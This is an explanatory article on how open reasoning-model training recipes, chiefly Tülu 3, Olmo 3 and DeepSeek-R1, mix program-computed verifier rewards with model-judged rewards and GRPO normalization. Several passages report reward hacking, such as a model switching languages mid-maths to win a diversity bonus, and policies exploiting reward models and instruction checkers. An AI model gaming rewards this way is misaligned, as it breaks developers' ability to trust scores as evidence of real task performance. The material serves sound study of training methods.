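# How open reasoning-model recipes combine verifiable and model-judged rewards

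## How rewards work when a reasoning model is trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers produce this behaviour mainly with reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates answers to a question, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with the known result. No program can score an essay or a piece of advice this way, so developers use a second model to score those. Most published recipes use both kinds of reward, but they differ in which tasks each kind covers and when it enters training.

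### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate chosen example responses, written by people or by a model. In rejection sampling, a model generates several responses to each question, and developers keep only those that pass a check.

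In preference training, a person or a model picks the better of two responses, and the developer trains on the pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate scoring model. The older method trains a scoring model on the pairs, then uses its scores as rewards in RL.

In RL, the model being trained is called the policy. An SFT example gives every word of a good response, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole response, so the policy has to find the words by trial and error. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the method as a loop of sampling many answers, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions. SFT usually passes over its data once or twice, but this loop can run for hundreds or thousands of passes because the policy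 writes new answers each time. Using new answers seems to help. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the policy as it changed. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but the second did clearly better later.

The order of stages is only a convention. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to RL. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes a round of RL, then more SFT, then more RL.

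RL trains a model to increase the grader's score, even when a higher score doesn't mean the model is doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. For example, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model that earned extra reward for unusual word sequences started writing in a different language during maths problems. A program computed that bonus, so reward hacking isn't limited to model graders.

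### Four sources of reward

A verifier is a program that checks an answer by fixed rules. In Lambert's example, the policy is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It puts its final answer in a marked box, the program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Any function that passes earns the reward, so a verifier can be used for tasks with more than one right answer, as long as there is a way to check them. Some developers give the reward only if every test passes, while others give it in proportion to the number passed.

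A format reward also comes from a program, but the program checks only form. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a software library, includes a format reward that gives 1 when a response puts its reasoning and answer between specified tags. Both responses in the manual's demonstration have correct arithmetic, but the one without tags scores 0.

Fixed rules can also reject correct answers. The sample verifier in the same manual compares two strings, so a response of 0.5 gets no reward if the answer key has 1/2. More careful programs handle fractions, but an answer in ordinary prose can take too many forms for any rule to cover. For these answers, developers can use reference-based judging, in which a language model compares the response with the known correct answer. The Qwen team prompts its earlier model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to do this, and says one reason is that rule-based checks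 wrongly reject some answers. The reward can be either 0 or 1, or it can also take values in between. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), the graded version of the reward is the probability that the judging model assigns to the first token of its output.

Reference-free judging uses no answer key. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where the grader has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of creative writing, where the grader receives only the question and the response. Some developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to break the grading into smaller questions. In *AutoRule* (2025), a judge decides whether the response satisfies each rule in a list, and the score is the share of rules satisfied.

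### Reward models and judges

Model graders come in two designs, one of which is the reward model. To build one, developers usually take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response A beats response B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a 3 on another.

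A judge is a language model that follows written instructions and can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. The distinction between judges and reward models has become less clear. DeepSeek trained the reward model for V3 on data that included the reasoning behind each score, and reported that this helps against reward hacking in some tasks. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares a grader that outputs a score directly with one that reasons first.

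Verifiers and model judges also shape models outside RL, when their verdicts are used to select or label training data rather than as rewards. Before Qwen3's first training stage, the Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove questions that were hard to verify and questions it could already answer without step-by-step reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, another model labelled the preference pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeekMath's researchers trained a reward model on labels from a rule-based check of the answers. Knowing which grader ran during RL is therefore not enough to establish where a model's preferences came from, since a recipe that uses only verifiers in RL may still include training examples that reflect a model judge's preferences.

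### Ways of combining rewards

The simplest method is to add rewards together. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. If each part is 0 or 1, a wrong answer inside the right tags gets the same total as a right answer outside them, which is one reason to choose weights with care. Hugging Face's library sums any number of reward functions supplied by the user, with optional weights. AutoRule adds the share of its rules that a response satisfies to a conventional reward model's score, though the two numbers may not have comparable ranges. Multiplying avoids that problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested both adding and multiplying quality and diversity scores, and multiplying did better on one of three benchmarks and about equally well on the other two.

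Routing sends each prompt to one grader. DeepSeek split R1's general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. In software, routing depends on a label attached to the prompt, and it fails if that label doesn't match the one the reward function expects. In an example in Hugging Face's manual, the dataset marks programming questions "code" while the reward function looks for "coding", so the example as printed would give those questions no reward.

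A developer can also make one reward depend on the result of another. *BaseReward* (2025), which concerns a reward model for text and images, first checks for an exact match with the known answer. The reward model scores the response only if there is no match, and its score is rescaled to between 0 and 1. This hybrid gave more consistent gains than either the exact-match rule or the reward model alone. It gives credit to correct answers in unexpected wording, but a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly can receive nearly as much reward as an exact match.

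Finally, different training stages can use different rewards. Qwen3's first RL stage used questions paired with verifiers, and a later stage added judged rewards for general tasks. DeepSeek-R1 likewise introduced preference rewards only at the end. In practice, these methods are often combined, and R1's last RL stage both routes and sums rewards. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert describes the clean split between subjective and verifiable scoring as a teaching device that rarely holds in real training.

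### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

However a developer combines the rewards, each response ends up with one number, and the RL algorithm determines how strongly that number changes the policy. Many of the open recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced to replace PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as that estimate. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16.

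For response *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If a verifier scores two right and two wrong responses to a maths question as 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a judge scores four responses to a request for a short poem as 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. The highest and lowest scores differ from the mean by only 0.02, but that is about 1.41 standard deviations, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0.

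| | Maths question, verifier | Poem, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.60 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| Advantage in GRPO | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.02, 0, −0.02, 0 |
| Divided by the standard deviation of all eight rewards | +1.40, +1.40, −1.40, −1.40 | +0.06, 0, −0.06, 0 |

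The judge's scores for the best and worst poems differ by only 0.04, but dividing by the standard deviation puts their advantages about 2.8 apart, compared with 2 for a right and a wrong answer. Verifier rewards of 0 and 1 limit how much division can magnify a difference. In a group of 16, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.24 (when one response differs from the other fifteen), so division multiplies a difference by about 4 at most, compared with about 71 in the poem group.

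The problem remains when the two rewards are added together. Suppose all four answers to a maths question are right and a judge also scores their style, for totals of 1.62, 1.60, 1.58 and 1.60. All four totals include the verifier's 1, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. The advantages are again +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and the update depends only on the style scores. As the policy learns to answer more questions reliably, more of its groups will contain only correct answers.

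Whether the magnification does harm depends on whether the small differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each reward as true quality plus noise. When the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it. The paper compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained against a reward model with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. GPT-4o decided those wins, so the gain reflects a model's judgment. The division made little difference on maths with 0-or-1 rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found only small differences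 between ways of normalizing on school maths, though its runs were short and its model had one billion parameters.

Division can also distort graded rewards that a formula computes exactly, without noise. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it using standard formulas that score the stated probability against the outcome. With division, the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it, but its probabilities became too extreme and its scores steadily worsened.

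There are still reasons to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning, credits this with keeping the training signal usable when rewards are sparse, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it puts prompts with different reward ranges on one scale. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) derives faster convergence under certain assumptions and predicts the benefit when the prompts still contributing to training differ widely. However, that derivation assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from a few samples. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the error in these estimates can grow in inverse proportion to the variance of a prompt's rewards, so prompts whose responses have the closest scores can get the noisiest updates.

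Developers differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. Du and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide. Hugging Face's library lets users turn the division off, with a warning that the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. It can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in the last row of the table, which restores most of the gap between a wrong answer and a slightly weaker poem. In a recipe that mixes verifiers and judges, this setting can matter as much as the reward weights, so knowing only which graders a developer used is not enough to tell how much each one counted.

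### What "open" covers

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer released. If the weights (the model's finished parameters) are free to download, anyone can run the model and measure what it does, but they can't tell from the weights which rewards produced it. A published description can explain the rewards, but readers have to take it largely on trust. Released data and code allow the most checking, because other researchers can repeat the training or change one reward and measure the effect. With checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, they can also measure what each stage added.

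Moonshot published a detailed technical report on Kimi k1.5 in January 2025 but released neither the weights nor the data, so nobody outside the company can check the report against the model. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have open weights but not open training data. According to Lambert, Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early replication of R1-Zero's method, was released with weights, data and code, and Olmo 3 Think has the fullest public record of any reasoning model, including its intermediate checkpoints. Lambert worked on Olmo 3 and so is not a neutral source on it, but anyone can inspect the files. Lambert also cautions that developers may use a technique without reporting it, so a published recipe that doesn't mention a model judge is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use one.

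## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: from judged preference pairs to judges inside RL

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published unusually complete accounts of how it trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, and Olmo 3, released a year later, after pretraining. In Tülu 3, a language model rated responses to build preference pairs before RL, but its ratings were not used as RL rewards. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model in the later release, Ai2 built preference pairs without a judge and used one during RL to score responses to about a fifth of the prompts.

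### Where the term "verifiable rewards" comes from

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called their last training stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Lambert recalls in *Farewell Ai2*, an Interconnects newsletter post about leaving the institute, that the team coined the term in that paper. The paper describes the method as a simplified form of earlier work such as STaR, which uses known answers to select good reasoning for a model to learn from. It also cites VinePPO, which had already used right-or-wrong rewards on the same two collections of maths problems. The team added a second kind of task, instruction-following that a program can check, and made the method part of training a general assistant.

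Tülu 3 started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, first at 8 and 70 billion parameters and later at 405 billion. Meta had released its own post-trained versions of these models, so the team could compare its results with Meta's on the same base.

Tülu 3's SFT stage used 939,344 prompts from a pool of more than 23 million. The researchers generally kept existing answers from people or strong models, and usually had GPT-4o write the missing ones. Tülu 3 was therefore trained to imitate other models' answers before any judge compared responses.

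### How GPT-4o's ratings became preference pairs

For most of the preference data, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool and had each one respond to the same prompt. Some of the responses came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, so that DPO would also train on the kind of text the policy was producing. GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and the researchers drew the rejected one at random from those with lower means. These made-up ratings show how the rule works:

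| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

Response A wins despite having the lowest instruction-following rating, because its other ratings make up for it. B, C and D are equally likely to become the rejected response. DPO uses only which response won, so a narrow win over B counts as much as a clear win over D.

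The process yielded 354,192 pairs, of which training used 271,409 for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. The 8B set includes 19,890 pairs that needed no rating. For these, GPT-4o relaxed one requirement in each prompt, and a response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original.

Lambert and colleagues also used programs to check more than 66,000 of the pairs that GPT-4o had rated. The prompts in these pairs contained checkable requirements, and the preferred response met them in only about 26,000 pairs. GPT-4o may not have been at fault for every failure, since all the responses to a prompt may have broken the requirement. Keeping only the pairs that passed raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, by one point and slightly lowered the average across benchmarks. The final data kept the unfiltered pairs, so DPO probably rewarded many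 responses that broke an explicit instruction.

The choice of judge seemed to matter little. Tülu 3 had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' benchmark averages ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest average, and Tülu 3 chose it partly for its price and convenience. The similar scores are weak evidence that the ratings were right, because five judges with the same biases would also produce similar policies.

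One such bias is a preference for long responses. To counter it, the team used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length. They also tried the older method, RL with a reward model. Without much tuning, it performed slightly worse than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one. Compute was therefore one reason the team used DPO instead of RL to train Tülu 3 on GPT-4o's preferences.

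### Tülu 3's RL stage: ten points or nothing

The reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

v(x, y) = 10 if the program finds the answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

Tülu 3 set the reward at 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. It trained with PPO and subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from the DPO model's. It also subtracted 10 points when a response reached the length limit before finishing.

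There were 29,946 prompts from three sources:

- **Grade-school maths:** 7,473 problems from the training set of GSM8K. The program takes the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer.
- **Competition maths:** 7,500 problems from the training set of MATH. The program tries several ways of finding the final answer, because models often ignore the requested format.
- **Checkable instructions:** 14,973 prompts that combine an ordinary request with one or more requirements from IFEval's list. Each type of requirement has its own checking function.

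Tülu 3 gives "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs" as one example of a checkable instruction. A program can count paragraphs, but three paragraphs of nonsense would pass. If the user also wants those paragraphs to comfort a friend who has just lost a job, no program can check that. Tülu 3's RL stage gives no reward for it, so the model learned about tone only in the earlier stages.

GPT-4o's preferences still had some influence during RL. The penalty kept the policy close to a model trained on those preferences, and the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward started as a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs. Neither decided whether an answer earned the 10 points. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward, but left the scores out because the results were noisier.

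For the 8B model, RL raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7% and IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%. All three tests closely resemble the training prompts, and the researchers picked the final checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores. On a new test they wrote with requirements that IFEval doesn't include, the final 8B model scored only 24.3%. Meta's own 8B model dropped almost as much, to 26.1%, so the gap isn't specific to Tülu 3. These results suggest that a model can learn to satisfy a particular set of checkers without getting much better at following precise instructions in general.

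For the 405B model, the team used only the MATH problems in this training, because the model had little left to gain on GSM8K and the instruction prompts hadn't helped much in early runs. The team stopped after 75 steps because it had run out of computing time.

Ai2 then applied the method to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model family trained following Tülu 3's practices, with an extended final RL stage that still uses verifiable rewards.

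### Olmo 3 builds pairs from a strong and a weak model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and three kinds of model trained from them. Think is the reasoning model, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained with RL directly from the base model. Training for Think and Instruct relied heavily on other developers' models. Think's SFT data has about 2.3 million examples, and much of the reasoning in them comes from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

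Olmo 3 dropped the rating step for Think's 200,000 preference pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one, both with reasoning switched on. The method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's response is usually better. Some pairs must be mislabeled, but the gap between the models is wide enough that most should be right.

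According to Ettinger and colleagues, a practical reason for the change was that Tülu 3's method needs responses from a varied pool of models, and the full reasoning was available for few reasoning models. They also found that the quality gap between the two responses in a pair mattered more than the quality of the better one. Fine-tuning a development model on Qwen3 32B's responses alone lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

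The Instruct model did use a judge for part of its preference data. The team first updated the Tülu 3 method, using newer models to write the responses and GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the judge. The resulting model averaged 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from training on the previous generation's data. The team suspected that the responses were all too good to differ much, so they made sure weaker models always contributed a response and used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. In the table above, that would always pair A with D. The average rose to 57.4. Strong-and-weak pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4, so the judge seems to have added something that the difference in model size did not.

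Both kinds of pair favoured long responses, so in the chat data for Instruct, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The researchers also ran what they call "vibe tests", in which they read sample responses from candidate models, and used their impressions when choosing checkpoints.

### The chat judge in Olmo 3's RL

Olmo 3 uses programs to score three kinds of task in RL. For maths, a program normalizes the answer and uses algebra software to compare it with the reference, giving a reward of 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. For code, a program runs test cases, and the team tried both rewarding the share of tests passed and giving a reward only when all of them passed. For instructions that a program can check, a response gets 1 only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, which can contain up to five.

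A judge model, Qwen3 32B with its reasoning switched off, scores each general chat response between 0 and 1. The team ran this model on its own machines. The judge uses a reference answer when the prompt comes with one and scores the response without a reference otherwise.

| RL prompts | Grader | Tülu 3 (8B and 70B) | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Program | 14,973 | 30,186 | 64,000 |
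| Checkable instructions | Program | 14,973 | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| Code | Program | none | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| General chat | Judge | none | 21,387 | 49,950 |
| Total | | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The judge therefore covers about 20% of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's. Think's chat prompts come in equal numbers from three sources, two of which supply reference answers. The first is a set of college-level exam questions answered by subject experts. The second is Tülu 3's SFT data, where GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompts and extracted a reference from each existing response. A model may have written that response, so the judge may be comparing one model's answer with another's. The third source, WildChat, is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

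Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses for Think's DPO stage and also grades chat responses in RL. If it tends to give higher scores to writing like its own, both stages push the policy toward Qwen3's style, and a high chat reward may partly reflect how closely the policy resembles Qwen3.

The RL algorithm also affects how much the judge counts. Olmo 3 uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences between judge scores stay small. The software also discards any group of responses that all earned the same reward, since there is nothing to learn from it, and the newer version draws replacement prompts. This filter removes maths groups whenever the answers are all right or all wrong, but it removes chat groups only when the judge gives every response exactly the same score. Chat prompts may therefore take up more of each training batch than their 20% share suggests,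 which would give the judge more influence.

Ettinger and colleagues still call the whole stage RLVR and list the chat judge among their "verifiers", although elsewhere they describe a mixture of verifiable and judge rewards. In Tülu 3, a fixed program computed the verifiable reward. A year later, the same institute used the name RLVR for a stage in which a language model supplied some of the scores, so a method described as RLVR may still involve a judge.

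### Why Ai2 brought a judge into RL

Ettinger and colleagues say they use a judge in RL mainly because training only on rewards computed by programs can make a model worse at conversation. When they trained a 7B model only on checkable instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval win rate tended to fall. When they trained it on a mix of all four kinds of task, it reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval win rate. They credit the judge's reward with keeping chat responses well formed.

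That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the mixed run added maths and code as well as judged chat, and any of these might have stopped the model from over-fitting to the instruction checkers. A run with the same mix but no judge would separate the judge's effect from that of the added maths and code. AlpacaEval also uses a language model to pick the winner, so a policy trained to score well with one model judge may do well there because of qualities that human readers wouldn't value.

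Tülu 3 penalized the policy for drifting away from the DPO model, which helped preserve the conversational style it had already learned. Olmo 3 dropped that penalty so that the policy could change more freely. Its judge may also help preserve conversational style, because the chat reward is one of the few things in RL that discourages bad writing when a program checks only the answer.

### Later releases from Ai2

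The first 32B Think model had 750 steps of RL. According to Ai2's website announcement, *Olmo 3*, the team later resumed that run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result on December 12, 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extended run reached 2,300 steps using the same prompts, so the judged share of the data did not change.

Olmo 3.1 appears to be Ai2's most recent full recipe for a general reasoning model. The institute's releases in late 2026 have other purposes. Olmicro, presented on November 30 in *Introducing Olmicro*, is a set of five small base models for studying how language models learn. DR Tulu 2, released a day later and described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, is a research agent with 4 billion parameters that trained in simulated search environments.

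### What the released files allow outsiders to check

For Tülu 3, Ai2 released the SFT examples, the preference pairs, the RL prompts, the training and evaluation code, and checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. Anyone can read the pairs, run a checking program on the preferred responses or have another judge rate them. Repeating the original GPT-4o ratings is harder because the model's weights are not public, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to keep the same version available.

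Olmo 3's release adds the pretraining data and the training logs, and its chat judge has open weights. Ettinger and colleagues also print the judge's instructions in an appendix, so an outsider can score a response with the same judge. It is harder to find out why the judge prefers one response to another, because the judge is a Qwen3 model and Qwen3's training data is not public.

Other researchers have begun to use these checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models from one training stage to the next to study how post-training changes the way models use what they have learned. With most open-weight models, researchers can compare only the base model and the finished one.

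Comparing checkpoints from before and after Olmo 3 Think's RL stage shows what changed, but not whether the change came from the programs that check answers, the model that judges them, or both. The RL-Zero models come closer to separating the two effects, because Ai2 trained 7B versions on maths, code, instructions and general tasks individually, as well as on a mixture. However, those models skipped SFT and DPO, so a reward may affect them differently from how it affects a model that has been through both stages.

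## DeepSeek-R1: reward models only in the last 400 steps

Much of the reasoning that Olmo 3 Think learned to imitate came from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 went through two rounds of RL. Programs computed all the rewards in the first round and in the first 1,300 steps of the second. DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 steps, to score responses to general requests but not to maths or code problems.

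The original *DeepSeek-R1* paper covers these preference rewards in one paragraph. DeepSeek later revised the paper, and *Nature* published a version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, with a long supplement. The later versions add the reward formula, the number of prompts and the instructions for DeepSeek's judge model.

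### R1-Zero and the case against reward models for reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero before R1, starting from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt template asked for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and otherwise left the model free to reason in any way. Programs computed the whole reward, with equal weight on accuracy and format:

R_rule = R_accuracy + R_format

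DeepSeek did not use a reward model to grade reasoning because it had found that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so its scores are least reliable on responses unlike those. RL keeps changing what the policy writes and favours whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. A run as long as R1-Zero's, about 10,000 steps, gives a policy many chances to produce such responses. A developer can collect new labels and retrain the reward model, but RL will then favour responses that the new model scores too highly, so the retraining may have to be repeated.

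DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step instead of the final answer. It found steps hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct was also hard, because labels from models may not be good enough and labels from people are too slow to collect at scale. DeepSeek also expected the policy to exploit any process reward model. These models did help pick the best of several finished responses, but DeepSeek decided this benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in RL.

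The argument is plausible, but DeepSeek published little evidence for it on reasoning tasks. Its one published example of reward hacking involves the helpfulness reward model, not one that graded reasoning. DeepSeek also doesn't say how much compute retraining would take. The supplement lists 101,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, with no separate entry for reward models.

DeepSeek objects to only some uses of a language model as a grader. Guo and colleagues report that fixed rules held up well against reward hacking, and so did a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. They found that the language model works best when the correct answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and that it generalizes poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is partly a matter of taste. Emma Jordan, an outside researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the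 hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, similarly says that what people like to read is subjective, so it suits reward-based training less well than maths and code do.

### A few thousand readable examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a "cold start", a short round of SFT on a few thousand long examples.

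R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each prompt. Programs kept those with correct final answers and removed any that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, also cleaned up the reasoning and added a summary after it.

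These examples gave R1 habits that no reward targeted. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, and acknowledges that it may also lead them to trust the model more than they should. The helpfulness reward model could later score the summaries separately from the reasoning.

A language model also helped build some of the verifiers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from the competition websites Codeforces and AtCoder. Their test cases weren't public, so DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated candidate tests. It then threw out tests that gave wrong results on submissions known to be correct, and from the rest selected tests that caught submissions known to be faulty.

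### The first RL round: verifiers and a language score

The supplement lists these prompts for R1's RL:

| Prompts | Number | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | Match with the known answer |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
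| General, helpfulness | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
| General, safety | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

These counts come from the supplement's text and total 166,000. The supplement's table lists only 17,000 programming problems of both kinds combined and 66,000 general prompts, which brings the total to 146,000. General prompts make up a little under half of either total, but DeepSeek did not use them until the end of the second round.

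According to the supplement, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. R1's maths reward therefore depended only on the final answer, not on whether the argument for it was valid. The science questions have a similar weakness because each has four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. Using verifiers makes errors in the reward easier to predict but doesn't remove them.

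To stop R1 from switching languages, DeepSeek added a further reward:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this share directly to the accuracy reward. Suppose one response to an English question is correct but has 10% of its reasoning in Chinese, while another is wrong and entirely in English. The first gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the second gets 0 + 1 = 1, so the correct answer still scores much higher. If every response in a group is correct, though, their rewards may differ only in the language share, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which R1 kept, can greatly amplify that difference.

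The language score reflects a human preference that a program can measure. DeepSeek kept it because people find single-language reasoning easier to read, even though it slightly reduced performance in DeepSeek's tests.

### 800,000 examples, some of them chosen by a judge

After the first RL round, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write training data. It generated several responses to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and discarded those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This produced about 600,000 examples.

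Fixed rules couldn't check the answers to some of the new prompts, so DeepSeek-V3 judged those responses instead. It received the question, a reference answer and the response, wrote an analysis, and then labelled the response "correct" or "incorrect". The sample instructions in the supplement define a correct response as one that fully matches the reference in reasoning and conclusion, and an incorrect response as one that has major errors or misses the point of the question. A response that reaches the right conclusion by a different valid method fits neither definition well, so the judge may have rejected some good solutions. DeepSeek doesn't report how many of the 600,000 examples V3 judged or how often its labels were wrong.

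DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, many of them from V3's SFT data. For some tasks, V3 wrote reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy. The published account describes no verifier or reward model selecting these examples.

The exact counts show how heavily this data leaned towards reasoning:

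| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General tasks account for 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because maths and code solutions are so much longer.

DeepSeek then restarted from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples, instead of continuing to train the model from the first RL round. The first round's rewards therefore affected the final R1 only through the responses that this model had written. DeepSeek used V3's judgments to choose which of those responses went into the data, so they also affected R1 through the data.

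### How DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model

The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with V3 choosing the better response in each pair.

DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer to the prompt first. V3 then compared both responses with that answer, corrected any mistakes, and considered whether each response was helpful, relevant, concise and, "when needed", creative. It then chose one of five verdicts: either response significantly better, either slightly better, or a tie. DeepSeek describes the reward as capturing human preferences, but V3 supplied the labels. If V3's own answer was wrong, it could mark down a correct response.

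To make the labels more reliable, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times and averaged the verdicts. It randomized which response came first, because judges can favour a response for its position. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. If the five verdicts count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, so DeepSeek would drop that pair. It would keep a pair only if V3 rated one response significantly better at least once.

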